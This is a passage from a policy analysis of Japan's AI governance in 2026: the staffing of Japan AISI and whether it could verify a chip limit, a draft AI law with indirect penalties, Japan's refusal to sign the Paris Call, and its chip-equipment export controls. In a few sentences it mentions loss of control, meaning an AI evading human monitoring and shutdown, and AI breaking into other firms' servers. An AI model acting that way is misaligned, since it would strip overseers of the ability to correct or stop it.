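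In April 2026, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office planning paper on strengthening the institute, concluded that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or test models itself. It relied on partner bodies and, more recently, contractors. For example, it published under its own name a tool that NEC and others had developed to check for harmful output. It did not examine models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) or for deliberate manipulation of users.

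At that point the institute had 31 staff, including people with other jobs at its host agency or partner bodies. The Cabinet Office put the British institute at about 200 staff and the American one at about 30, though the American figure dated from 2024. Japan AISI estimated its American counterpart's staff at about 60 in March 2026.

Funding is no longer the institute's obvious weakness. It received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly six times the American centre's annual $10 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used. The ¥8.8 billion is also meant to pay for test facilities, tools for checking Japanese-language output and AI agents, and robot safety research at a partner institute. But supplementary budgets are one-off, and the Cabinet Office recognises a need for stable funding.

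The institute was due to grow to 60 people during fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Takaichi has set a target of 200, to match Britain. Recruiting that many people will probably be difficult. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute attributes its hiring difficulties to a general shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information policies and whose layers of governance slow its responses.

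Japan AISI belongs to an international network of ten members that first met in November 2024. The others are the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The network runs joint tests of AI models, including one on how well evaluation methods work in different languages, and Japan has led this work. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026 they published a paper on where they agreed and disagreed about evaluation.

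Neither China nor Taiwan belongs to the network. Their absence matters little for comparing test methods, but a chip limit could not work without them.

### Could Japan AISI check a chip limit?

The Cabinet Office paper gives a detailed list of future tasks for the institute, from writing guidelines for AI agents to testing whether models can help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The list doesn't include counting chips, inspecting data centres or studying their electricity use.

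| What a chip limit needs | What Japan AISI has or plans | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Support for the government's Article 16 studies | Compulsory reports from owners, and any task involving hardware |
| Access to sites | Voluntary cooperation with developers | A right of entry and trained inspectors |
| Power data | Nothing specific | Access to electricity records and staff to interpret them |
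| Knowledge of what chips are doing | Model evaluators, with test facilities planned | Access to operators' systems, and experience of monitoring them |
| Protection of secrets | Planned use of security clearances | Common information rules among its member bodies |
| Legal authority | Technical advice to ministries | Power to issue orders and impose penalties |

The existing Act offers a modest start on counting AI chips. A survey of how many chips data centres hold would plausibly qualify as research into AI trends under Article 16. Large cloud companies might well answer, especially if METI asked. But any of them could decline, as the image company could in the earlier example, and an owner hiding chips would have a strong reason to. Customs records might be more useful, since Japan must import most of the AI chips it uses.

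Power data could help to check the answers. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for satellite detection imply about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A site that declared 2,000 of them should draw roughly two megawatts, and if it drew ten, inspectors would want an explanation. The method is weak for small clusters, because 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold in the MIRI draft, would use only about 16 kilowatts, which would be hard to notice in an office building's electricity use.

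The institute falls furthest short of what a limit would require on site access. Its dealings with developers depend on their goodwill. In October 2025 it signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic on sharing information about evaluations and developing tests. The memorandum does not seem to have secured early access to every model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes a letter from the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete. He wrote that Anthropic made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

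The British institute was shut out too, despite its larger staff and closer ties with developers. ITPro reported, citing Politico's sources, that the White House later asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share further new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Weak access is thus a problem for safety institutes generally, and is little evidence that Japan is especially reluctant to inspect.

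Skill is a smaller obstacle, though the institute's existing skills would only partly carry over. Japan AISI's evaluators test what a finished model can do and whether it produces harmful output. A chip inspector would need to work out from a cluster's activity whether it was training a model or running one. The institute's partner bodies may have people who could learn this, but under the Cabinet Office plan to add 13 officials on secondment, only three would work on AI security and national security.

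Hiring more staff wouldn't give Japan AISI legal powers. The AI Promotion Act doesn't mention the institute, and the powers in Article 16 belong to "the national government". Even making the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of the institute would require a change in the law.

METI would be a more likely inspector. It already licenses exports of chipmaking tools, oversees the electricity industry and shares responsibility for Japan AISI's host agency. It could run a chip register and ask the institute for technical advice, but it would need a new or amended law to make companies report and let inspectors in.

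## Why is Japan adding penalties to its AI law, and what would they cover?

The Japanese government is drafting a law that would require some AI companies to report to it and would penalise those that refuse. On 27 November 2026, one of its expert panels presented the outline of a bill to amend the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet had passed eighteen months earlier without penalties. Officials had grown more worried that powerful models would help people carry out cyberattacks or terrorism, and some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under the existing law. The new duties would apply to companies that offer powerful AI services in Japan, whatever chips they own.

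### How the review began

AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, the advisory bodies whose 2025 interim report shaped the original Act, expected the government to revisit it. The report recommended combining existing laws with guidelines and then continuing to study what future risks might require.

Those risks looked much nearer after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Six weeks later, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026), a white paper on turning Japan into an "AI-driven state". One heading calls for a move from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust", which allows for penalties but does not propose them.

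In late October the government set up a working group to review the legal system for AI. The group's founding paper cites growing concern that powerful AI could seriously endanger people's lives if misused or if it behaved unexpectedly, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 news report based on the group's documents. Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor, chairs the group. The other six members are two academics, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

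Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister, opened the first meeting on 28 October and said it was no longer enough to ask whether to tighten or loosen regulation. The group's secretariat presented a first draft of the legal changes on 11 November, two days after Prime Minister Takaichi mentioned the review at a French-hosted conference. The group then held its third meeting by circulating papers, and issued an outline on 18 November. The draft followed on 27 November.

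The whole sequence took a month, compared with about seven months for the study group behind the 2025 Act to reach its interim report. This suggests that officials already had a fairly clear idea of what they wanted when the working group first met.

### The gap the working group found

Article 16 of the Act lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI, but companies can decline to help. The working group wrote in its November outline that "some businesses" had not cooperated with such investigations. It did not name the companies or the investigations, so it is hard to judge how serious the refusals were.

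At the October meeting, members had already pointed to other weaknesses. Article 16 covers cases where someone's rights have been harmed, and one member questioned whether officials could ask for reports when they only feared harm. Another noted that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules. One member thought it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. The minutes do not attribute remarks to individuals.

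Other members argued that the AI Act should not cover every risk involving AI, and that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them.

The secretariat divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and divided risks into specified risks and all others. Of the four resulting combinations, it considered hard law necessary only for high-performing AI with a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three.

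By 18 November the group had settled on the specified risks. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) lists misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. Sexual deepfakes would probably remain outside the new duties, although they were a main concern of the Diet's 2025 resolutions.

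### What companies would have to do

The working group's November outline lists five items for the law: a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report, state powers to recommend and order changes, penalties, and a larger role for Japan AISI. The draft of 27 November adds some detail, and Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on several Japanese and foreign outlets, describes it fairly fully.

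Providers would have to stop their models from giving answers that help with cyberattacks or with the weapons listed above. They would also have to prevent a model from exceeding its bounds, for instance by breaking into another company's servers, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, which cites the Kyodo news agency. Infobae, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that providers would also have to check the identity or attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities.

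Companies would report to the government when they detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The drafters have not chosen a deadline. They cite the 15 days that California generally allows and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois laws due to take effect in 2027.

The statute would create the duty, and government guidelines much like Japan's existing soft law would set out the technical requirements for meeting it. This is a smaller break with Japanese practice than the talk of penalties suggests. It is probably also sensible, since officials could revise guidelines as models change much more easily than the Diet could amend a statute.

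The business newspaper Nikkei reported that officials might inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards, but in the text of 27 November the drafters propose only to consider whether the government needs that power. If it does, they would restrict its use and protect trade secrets.

Japan AISI might carry out technical investigations for the government. The working group's members write in their outline that the institute already evaluates the safety of AI models, but in April it still had too few staff to test models itself. Its larger role would therefore depend as much on hiring as on the new law.

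### How the indirect penalty works

The working group calls its penalty "indirect" because it punishes a company for defying the government, not for how the company develops or uses AI. In its outline, the group rejects direct penalties for acts or omissions in AI research and use.

If a foreign company's chatbot helped someone break into a Japanese hospital's computers, the company would have to tell the government. Officials could then demand information about what happened, and ignoring that demand would be punishable. If they concluded that the company's safeguards were inadequate, they would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, it would receive an order. It would face a penalty for its safeguards only if it disobeyed that order, even if weak safeguards had made the attack possible.

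It is less clear what would happen if the company kept quiet about the attack. In the account that Infobae relays, companies are punished only for defying an order or a request for reports, so a company that hid an incident might escape punishment until officials asked about it. However, the 18 November outline lists penalties for breaching the "reporting duty", which could include a duty to report incidents without being asked. Because officials cannot ask about incidents they don't know of, the bill will need to settle whether companies can be punished for staying silent.

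Some members had been open to going further, and the ideas discussed at the October meeting included emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake. The group rejected direct punishment, and press accounts of the 27 November draft don't mention emergency orders.

Shiozaki has described the rules mainly as a way to ensure that the state can gather enough information "in necessary or urgent cases", according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

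The drafters have not set a penalty amount and propose using other Japanese digital laws as a guide. Nikkei reported a maximum of ¥100 million, or about $627,000. The working group's papers compare European and American rules, and the EU's penalties are far higher.

| | Compute threshold | What the threshold does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Officials presume that the model poses "systemic risk" | 3% of world turnover or €15 million |
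| California and similar state laws | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model counts as a "frontier model" | $1 million |
| Japan's draft | None yet | Training compute may help decide which services qualify | None yet (¥100 million according to Nikkei) |

A company with $20 billion in annual sales could in theory owe $600 million under the EU's rules, nearly a thousand times Nikkei's figure of ¥100 million. A fine that small would matter little to a large AI developer. The developer might worry more about publicly defying an order from the Japanese government, particularly if it wanted public contracts or corporate customers in Japan.

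### Who would have to comply

A service would have to meet two tests to be covered. The AI must be powerful enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, and it must have enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. The drafters have not said how many users that would take. Services with no intended users in Japan and no connection to the country would be exempt, and the drafters are considering an exemption for specialised services whose design makes them low-risk.

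Foreign companies would be covered on the same terms. The working group wrote that a foreign service with a certain level of use in Japan should "naturally" be subject to the rules. The draft names no companies, but Jiji Press reported that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. According to Infobae, the Seoul Economic Daily also mentions Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A Japanese business that builds someone else's model into its own product would usually have lighter duties. The group reasoned that the model's supplier is better placed to make it safe, and that imposing the same duties on everyone further down the chain could discourage innovation. People who only use AI would face no penalty under the new rules, though ordinary criminal law would still apply to an attacker.

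This arrangement works best when one identifiable company runs the model and sells access to it. It works less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's help. Members raised the case of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. If a Japanese company built a service on such a model, officials would have no supplier to hold responsible.

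Enforcing the rules abroad is another difficulty. Members warned that if the government could not enforce them against foreign companies, the burden would fall on domestic ones. A developer with no office or assets in Japan could ignore a fine more easily than OpenAI, which has a Japanese subsidiary.

### Is compute a good place to draw the line?

The EU and California use training compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily before a training run starts, while dangerous abilities may become apparent only after testing. A fixed number also lets companies know in advance whether a rule applies to them, which was one of the working group's aims.

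At the October meeting, however, a speaker told members that the compute needed for a given capability would fall over time, and argued that the government should also classify models by measuring what they can do. If that compute falls about threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take roughly 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in two. Soon after that, a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's threshold.

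Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third of the EU threshold. If Japan copied either foreign threshold and used no other test, the model would fall outside the rules, even though, according to press reports, they are expected to cover DeepSeek.

Capability tests can miss abilities that testers don't know how to elicit, and Japan AISI would need more staff to run them. Companies would also find the results harder to predict. Training compute remained a possible measure in the 27 November draft, so the drafters seem likely to combine compute with capability tests.

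The objection also applies to chip limits, since the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling on cluster size. But there is more reason to rely on compute in a treaty than in a safety law, because inspectors can count chips before anyone trains a model, while capability tests come too late to stop the training. A government could therefore prefer capability tests in its domestic law and still accept a limit on hardware.

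### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from abroad. It asked them about the risks of AI, their own safety work and the rules they thought necessary. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers of Sakana AI and OpenAI. The positions of Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them, differ.

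Anthropic went furthest in supporting binding rules. Its Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and backed clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested legal duties to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted one model evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima Process count towards the legal duty.

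That last proposal would give Japan's voluntary framework a legal use, but the framework would suit that use poorly without changes, because the unverified Hiroshima reports omit confidential details that a regulator investigating a dangerous model would probably need.

Google urged the government to avoid a "rigid approach" and any duties that companies must meet before they offer a model. It wanted incident reports to fit with existing cyber-incident rules and to cover only events that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also asked for the same safety standards for all companies, regardless of their size, their nationality or whether their models are open-weight.

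SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model subsidiary, was most concerned about fairness between domestic and foreign companies. It argued that rules that did not cover services run from abroad would put companies that took precautions in Japan at a disadvantage. It also asked the government to limit reports to what it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

The working group accepted much of this and promised to align its rules with foreign ones, avoid duplicate reporting, take care with trade secrets and include foreign services. It seems to have rejected Google's position on incident reporting, because companies would also have to report a concrete risk before harm occurred. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports don't appear in the accounts of the draft either.

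The companies' interests may have shaped their support for some regulation. Anthropic already publishes detailed safety reports, so a rule requiring similar ones from competitors would add relatively little to its own burden. Still, the group had evidence that a leading developer would accept binding duties in Japan, which weakened the argument that any penalty would drive AI companies away. None of the questions to the companies concerned chips or data centres.

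### Does the draft make a chip limit more likely?

Tokyo may give up soft law once a danger looks concrete. The timing supports this reading. The government decided against penalties in 2025, saw evidence in 2026 that models could find and exploit serious security flaws, and proposed penalties within months. The working group explicitly reserved hard law for dangers that had begun to take shape and that existing laws could not handle. It counted unexpected behaviour by AI among these dangers, which overlaps with the fears of people who propose chip limits.

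The group also cited the EU and California, where developers already have legal duties, and it wants Japan's rules to match. This fits Kosterit's account of Tokyo following other governments when it drew up the original Act. If that account is right, a chip agreement that Washington had already accepted would have a better chance in Tokyo than one that Japan would have to accept first.

But the working group's members also wrote that regulating AI development and use as such was "not appropriate", and that there was "no need to change" the national policy of promoting both. They kept the voluntary approach as the general rule. Under the draft, a company could train a model of any size, as long as it took the required precautions when it offered the model as a service. A chip limit would restrict development directly, by capping the hardware available to every developer, however carefully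 they behaved.

The group also paid less attention to development as the review went on. On 11 November the secretariat still planned to consider how to regulate research, development and the provision of services. A week later the outline placed the new duties on companies that provide AI services. The amendment would apparently place no duties on a laboratory that trained a very powerful model in Japan and kept it for internal use, or on a data centre that rented the laboratory its chips.

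Shishido's other panel supports the same conclusion. On 24 November he chaired the first meeting of twelve experts who will examine regulatory reforms to bring AI into wider use, as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* reports. They will consider, for instance, who should pay when an AI agent buys something by mistake, and hope to report as early as June 2027. The government is trying to encourage AI use by removing legal uncertainty.

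The second reading fits the text better and is more relevant to an output cap or a cluster-size limit. The first is more useful for judging whether Japan might accept a chip register, since the amendment would establish that the government can require AI companies to report and can punish those that refuse. A register would still need a separate legal basis, because the proposed power applies to providers of powerful AI services, and many chip owners don't provide such services.

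The government still has to turn the outline into a bill. It plans a public consultation, is working with the parties in the ruling coalition, and aims to submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. The threshold for coverage, the size of the fines and the power of inspection are all undecided. The decision on inspection would be the most informative of the three about chip limits, because Japan would have to allow officials to enter AI companies' premises before it could promise other countries a reliable count of chips.

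## Why did Japan decline to sign the Paris Call of November 2026?

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting on AI security that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister Takaichi took part, but Japan did not sign, although the Call was much milder than the penalties for AI companies that officials in Tokyo were drafting at the time. The Call is voluntary, so Japan's usual preference for soft law can't explain the decision. The government gave only a brief reason, so several explanations are possible.

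### Who attended and who signed

About fifty people joined the meeting, many by video. The Élysée, the French presidency, listed leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also took part, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD, researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. No EU officials were on the list, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX.

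Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and the United States took part without signing. The Netherlands signed despite its large stake in chipmaking equipment as the home of the scanner maker ASML, though the published accounts of the text mention neither chips nor compute.

Ten AI companies also signed, according to a Canadian government statement summarised in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Japan's Sakana AI, so at least one Japanese company found the text acceptable. Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not sign, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

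Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the governments that endorsed the Call. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the French and Canadian lists omit Japan and the Japanese government confirmed that it had not signed.

### What the signatories promised

The Call mainly concerns independent evaluation. Signatories agreed to create a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, using the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes Japan AISI. Evaluators would look at misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and at ways people could lose control of a system. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

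They also promised better early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Developers accepted the most specific responsibilities. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight, and build in ways to shut the models down. In return, governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

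The Élysée's communiqué on the Paris Call contains no timetable or system of sanctions, as the Lebanese news site Libnanews notes in *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but expected the call to fail because no regulators would follow up.

Much of this resembles the safety and reporting duties that Japan was preparing to write into law. The Call goes further on whistleblowers, the public repository and cross-border liability, but overall it would have burdened companies less than Japan's own bill.

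### What Takaichi and Kihara said

After the meeting, Takaichi summarised her remarks on X, in a post reproduced by the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp (2026). She described misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks, and loss of control, as new security challenges that cross borders and require international cooperation. ASCII.jp describes loss of control as an AI system evading human monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, leaving people struggling to regain command of it. People who propose chip limits base their case on this danger, which a Japanese prime minister has now publicly acknowledged.

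She was much less definite about remedies. She wrote that Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that various approaches were possible, including on oversight, and that countries should discuss them further with both innovation and risk in mind. She promised to urge other governments to use the Hiroshima Process effectively. She also mentioned the review of Japan's AI law and offered to work with others on risk assessment and information sharing, drawing on Japan AISI's expertise.

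Takaichi also said that Japan would soon host an "AI summit", but gave no date or agenda. She linked it to the free and open Indo-Pacific, Japan's long-running foreign policy programme. Governments have held several such summits since Britain's in 2023. The one in Paris in February 2025 drew participants from more than 100 countries, according to the closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Hosting a summit would let Japan shape its own text, which perhaps gave it a reason not to adopt a French one first.

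Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara explained on 10 November why Japan had not signed. He said Japan should not prejudge any specific approach at this stage, but did not say which approach in the Call he meant. According to press accounts relayed by ASCII.jp, he also said the government was considering its response in light of international discussions. His wording leaves open a later signature, whereas El Balad reports a decision not to sign.

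Japan does not appear to have joined since, although the Call remains open. On 2 December, ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) still described the signatories as Canada, France and four other countries. This is weak evidence because it is only background in a report about a cyberattack on the Canadian government, but there would probably have been some attention if Japan had joined.

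### The G7 group that Washington would not join

France had earlier tried a different approach through the G7, which it chaired in 2026. It proposed a high-level expert group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, held two ministerial meetings on the idea, in September and October, but failed to get an agreement.

She told the French Senate that Washington wanted to follow its own approach and was not ready to join a statement with the other six G7 members. It asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. Politico Europe reported her account, which the Ukrainian news site UA.News summarises in *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An anonymous White House official told Politico that the French plan was vague and risked creating unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed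 to President Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together on AI.

After a virtual meeting of technology ministers on 20 October, France could publish only a summary in its own name as chair. The summary mentioned considering closer coordination on risks, shared incident data and a separate high-level group, but did not commit the other members. Twenty days later Macron presented the Paris Call, which covers many of the same topics and did not need US agreement. France planned to return to the G7 proposal in December.

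Le Hénanff described the United States as the one country standing apart from the other six G7 members, which suggests that Japan was prepared to support the G7 text. If so, Japan accepted joint testing and incident sharing in October but declined a similar text in November. However, this evidence is second-hand, and as a French minister she had good reason to present the other members as united.

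### Four possible explanations

Short notice may have been one reason. France told Tokyo about the meeting only late in the previous week, Kihara said at the same press conference, according to Jiji Press. That left a few days, including a weekend, to clear a declaration with ministries that were rewriting the AI law. Takaichi had a domestic political reason to attend regardless, because critics had attacked her for missing a G7 leaders' call at 9.30 p.m. on 2 October, and missing another late call would have looked bad. She could therefore have agreed to attend before officials had decided anything about the text.

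Kihara mentioned the short notice to explain why she attended, not why Japan did not sign. Six governments still signed, although France may have consulted some of them earlier. The ideas were also familiar to Tokyo, because G7 ministers had been discussing similar ones since September. Short notice can explain why Japan did not sign on 9 November, but it becomes a weaker explanation the longer Japan stays out.

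Signing the Paris Call would have caused some diplomatic friction with the United States, which had stayed out of it and had blocked its G7 counterpart weeks earlier. Japan depends on the United States for its defence and has joined American-led declarations on AI supply chains. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

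Britain, another close American ally, also did not sign the Call. The UK government's readout, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), records the prime minister's support for international cooperation and his plans for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but does not mention the Call. American influence does not necessarily explain Britain's absence. When Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, a government spokesman cited the national interest and said he did not know why the United States had also refused, according to TRT Global's *61 pays s'engagent pour une IA "ouverte", "inclusive" et "éthique"*.

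Canada signed the call even though it is also an American ally. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, acknowledged in December that the US administration took a different position, but noted that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic supported such initiatives. Japan's own bill is also hard to explain as simple deference to Washington, since it would put legal duties on the same American companies. There is no public evidence that Washington asked Japan not to sign.

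Japan may have declined because its legal review was unfinished. Kihara's phrase "at this stage" fits this explanation best. The working group did not see a first draft of the legal changes until two days after the meeting. Signatories promised to clarify liability for large-scale damage, but the Japanese panel on AI liability did not meet until 24 November. Officials could reasonably have wanted to avoid a public commitment on questions they had just asked experts to study.

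However, the Call was non-binding, so signing it would not have constrained Japan's drafters. The Canadian government signed while proposing its own AI legislation. Since Japan's draft was heading in much the same direction as the Call, signing might even have helped officials justify the draft to companies.

Japan may have declined to sign because it preferred the Hiroshima Process. Takaichi told the meeting that the process served as a common foundation for governing AI. ABC Color's account of the Call mentions the network of safety institutes but not the Hiroshima Process, so signing could have looked like accepting a rival framework in which France set the terms. Japan's plan to host its own summit fits this explanation.

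Still, a country can belong to both. France and Canada are in the G7, and France presided over the latest version of the Hiroshima reporting questionnaire. This motive could explain why Tokyo was in no hurry, but it hardly explains why it could not support both.

I think the review and the wait for Washington are compatible explanations, because either would have made delay attractive and together they would have made it easy.

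### What would tell them apart

Japan's later conduct should help, because each explanation leads to a different expectation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Records show that Tokyo first saw the text days before the meeting, and Japan signs soon afterwards | Tokyo had a draft in October, or Japan is still outside in spring 2027 |
| Alignment with Washington | Japan joins a G7 expert group only after the United States does | Japan signs the Call while Washington stays out |
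| Unfinished review | Japan signs once its AI bill is settled in 2027 | The bill passes and Japan still does not sign |
| Hiroshima Process | Japan proposes similar commitments through the process or at its own summit | Japan backs a separate framework without linking it to the process |

The G7 talks that France planned for December offer the earliest test of whether alignment with Washington explains Japan's decision. If Washington refused again and Japan agreed to form a group with the other five members, that explanation would look weak. If Japan agreed only when the United States did, the explanation would gain support, though Japan could also do this because it generally prefers complete G7 agreement.

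### What follows for a chip limit

Japan was drafting stricter duties for AI companies when it declined to sign the Call, which suggests that it did not find the Call's obligations too demanding. Its refusal to sign a declaration without penalties therefore does not necessarily mean that it would resist a binding treaty with production quotas and foreign inspectors.

Signing also offered Japan little. When a text has no legal effect and the two leading AI powers have not signed it, a minor doubt about its timing or wording can be enough reason to stay out. A chip limit would burden Japan far more but, unlike the Call, it could give Japan some assurance that the United States and China were restraining themselves.

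What Japan's refusal suggests about its stance on a chip limit depends on the reason for it. If Japan declined because it had only a few days' notice, the refusal would have no bearing on a treaty that governments spent months negotiating. If it was following Washington, the refusal could even point towards acceptance of a chip limit, since the MIRI plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China. If the reason was an unfinished law, Japan would take longer to join a limit than to sign the Call, because it has no legal basis for a compulsory chip register. Attachment to the Hiroshima Process would bode worst for a limit, as none of the Process's commitments concerns hardware.

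A declaration from September 2026 is a closer comparison to a binding chip limit than the Paris Call. Finland and Norway led a statement in which leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems crossed certain thresholds. A chip limit would need an institution like this. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also lists the leaders of Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates among the 22 signatories, but a Singaporean newspaper is unlikely to have missed Japan. Japan's absence may not mean it objected, since the organisers may never have asked Tokyo, and France, which launched the Paris Call seven weeks later, had not signed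 the September statement either.

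## How did Japan come to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment?

Japan put a binding rule on some of the hardware behind AI on 23 July 2023, more than three years before it declined to sign the Paris Call. Since then, companies have needed a licence from METI to export 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, and anyone who exports them without one can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The government acted after pressure from the United States, without asking the Diet for a new law.

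### From Washington's controls to Tokyo's

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Liu (2025), in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, calls the curbs sweeping, although they exempted the Chinese plants of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. American toolmakers lost sales in China, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell similar machines there. Unless the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar restrictions, Chinese fabs would change suppliers and American companies would bear much of the cost.

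In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on restricting exports of chipmaking tools. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't check how closely Japan's rule matches what the government promised. Japan's trade ministry, METI, issued its ordinance on 23 May 2023. The Dutch government announced its own controls on 30 June, about three weeks before the Japanese ones took effect.

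METI's outline of the ordinance (2023) gives its purpose as preventing military use. It says METI wanted to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, and that METI considered other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, the government publicly denied that it was aligning itself with the United States and stressed that its rules differed in content.

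Japan's controls differed from the US controls in several ways, but their timing makes it unlikely that Japan would have acted in 2023 if Washington had not acted first.

### How METI could act without a new law

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires exporters to get the minister's permission for certain goods, and Article 25 does the same for certain technology. Two cabinet orders under the Act list the controlled goods and technology in tables known together as the control list, and a ministerial ordinance of 1991 sets the exact specifications.

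METI could act alone in May 2023 because it amended only the ordinance and its own guidance. Adding a new category takes a cabinet decision. In March 2025, for example, the cabinet approved new entries for very-low-temperature cooling equipment and some silicon and germanium materials (METI notice, 2025). The Diet does not vote on either kind of change.

METI can require a toolmaker to apply for an export licence by amending an ordinance, which takes a few months. The AI Promotion Act gives ministries no comparable power, so new duties for AI companies require the Diet to pass a law. Some of the contrast between Japan's soft AI rules and its hard export rules therefore comes from existing law rather than from a considered view that one industry deserves gentler treatment.

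The 23 items cover most of the steps in making a chip. Baker McKenzie (2023), another law firm, counts eleven types of tool for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for inspection and one for annealing (heating the wafer to repair or alter its layers). Exporting software designed for the listed tools also requires a licence.

Each entry describes a machine by the technology it uses or by a performance threshold, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains. A rule that covered every etching tool would catch machines that make chips for washing machines. American rules also look at the factory where the machine will go. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, they already restrict cryogenic etching tools, which cut patterns at very low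 temperatures, if the buyer's fab makes any of these:

- logic chips below the 16/14-nanometre generation;
- DRAM, the memory that computers work from, below 18 nanometres;
- NAND, the memory that stores data without power, with 128 or more layers.

An exporter can test a machine's performance on its own premises, but it has a much harder time finding out what a foreign fab makes and whether the fab will make something else next year.

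### What an exporter has to do

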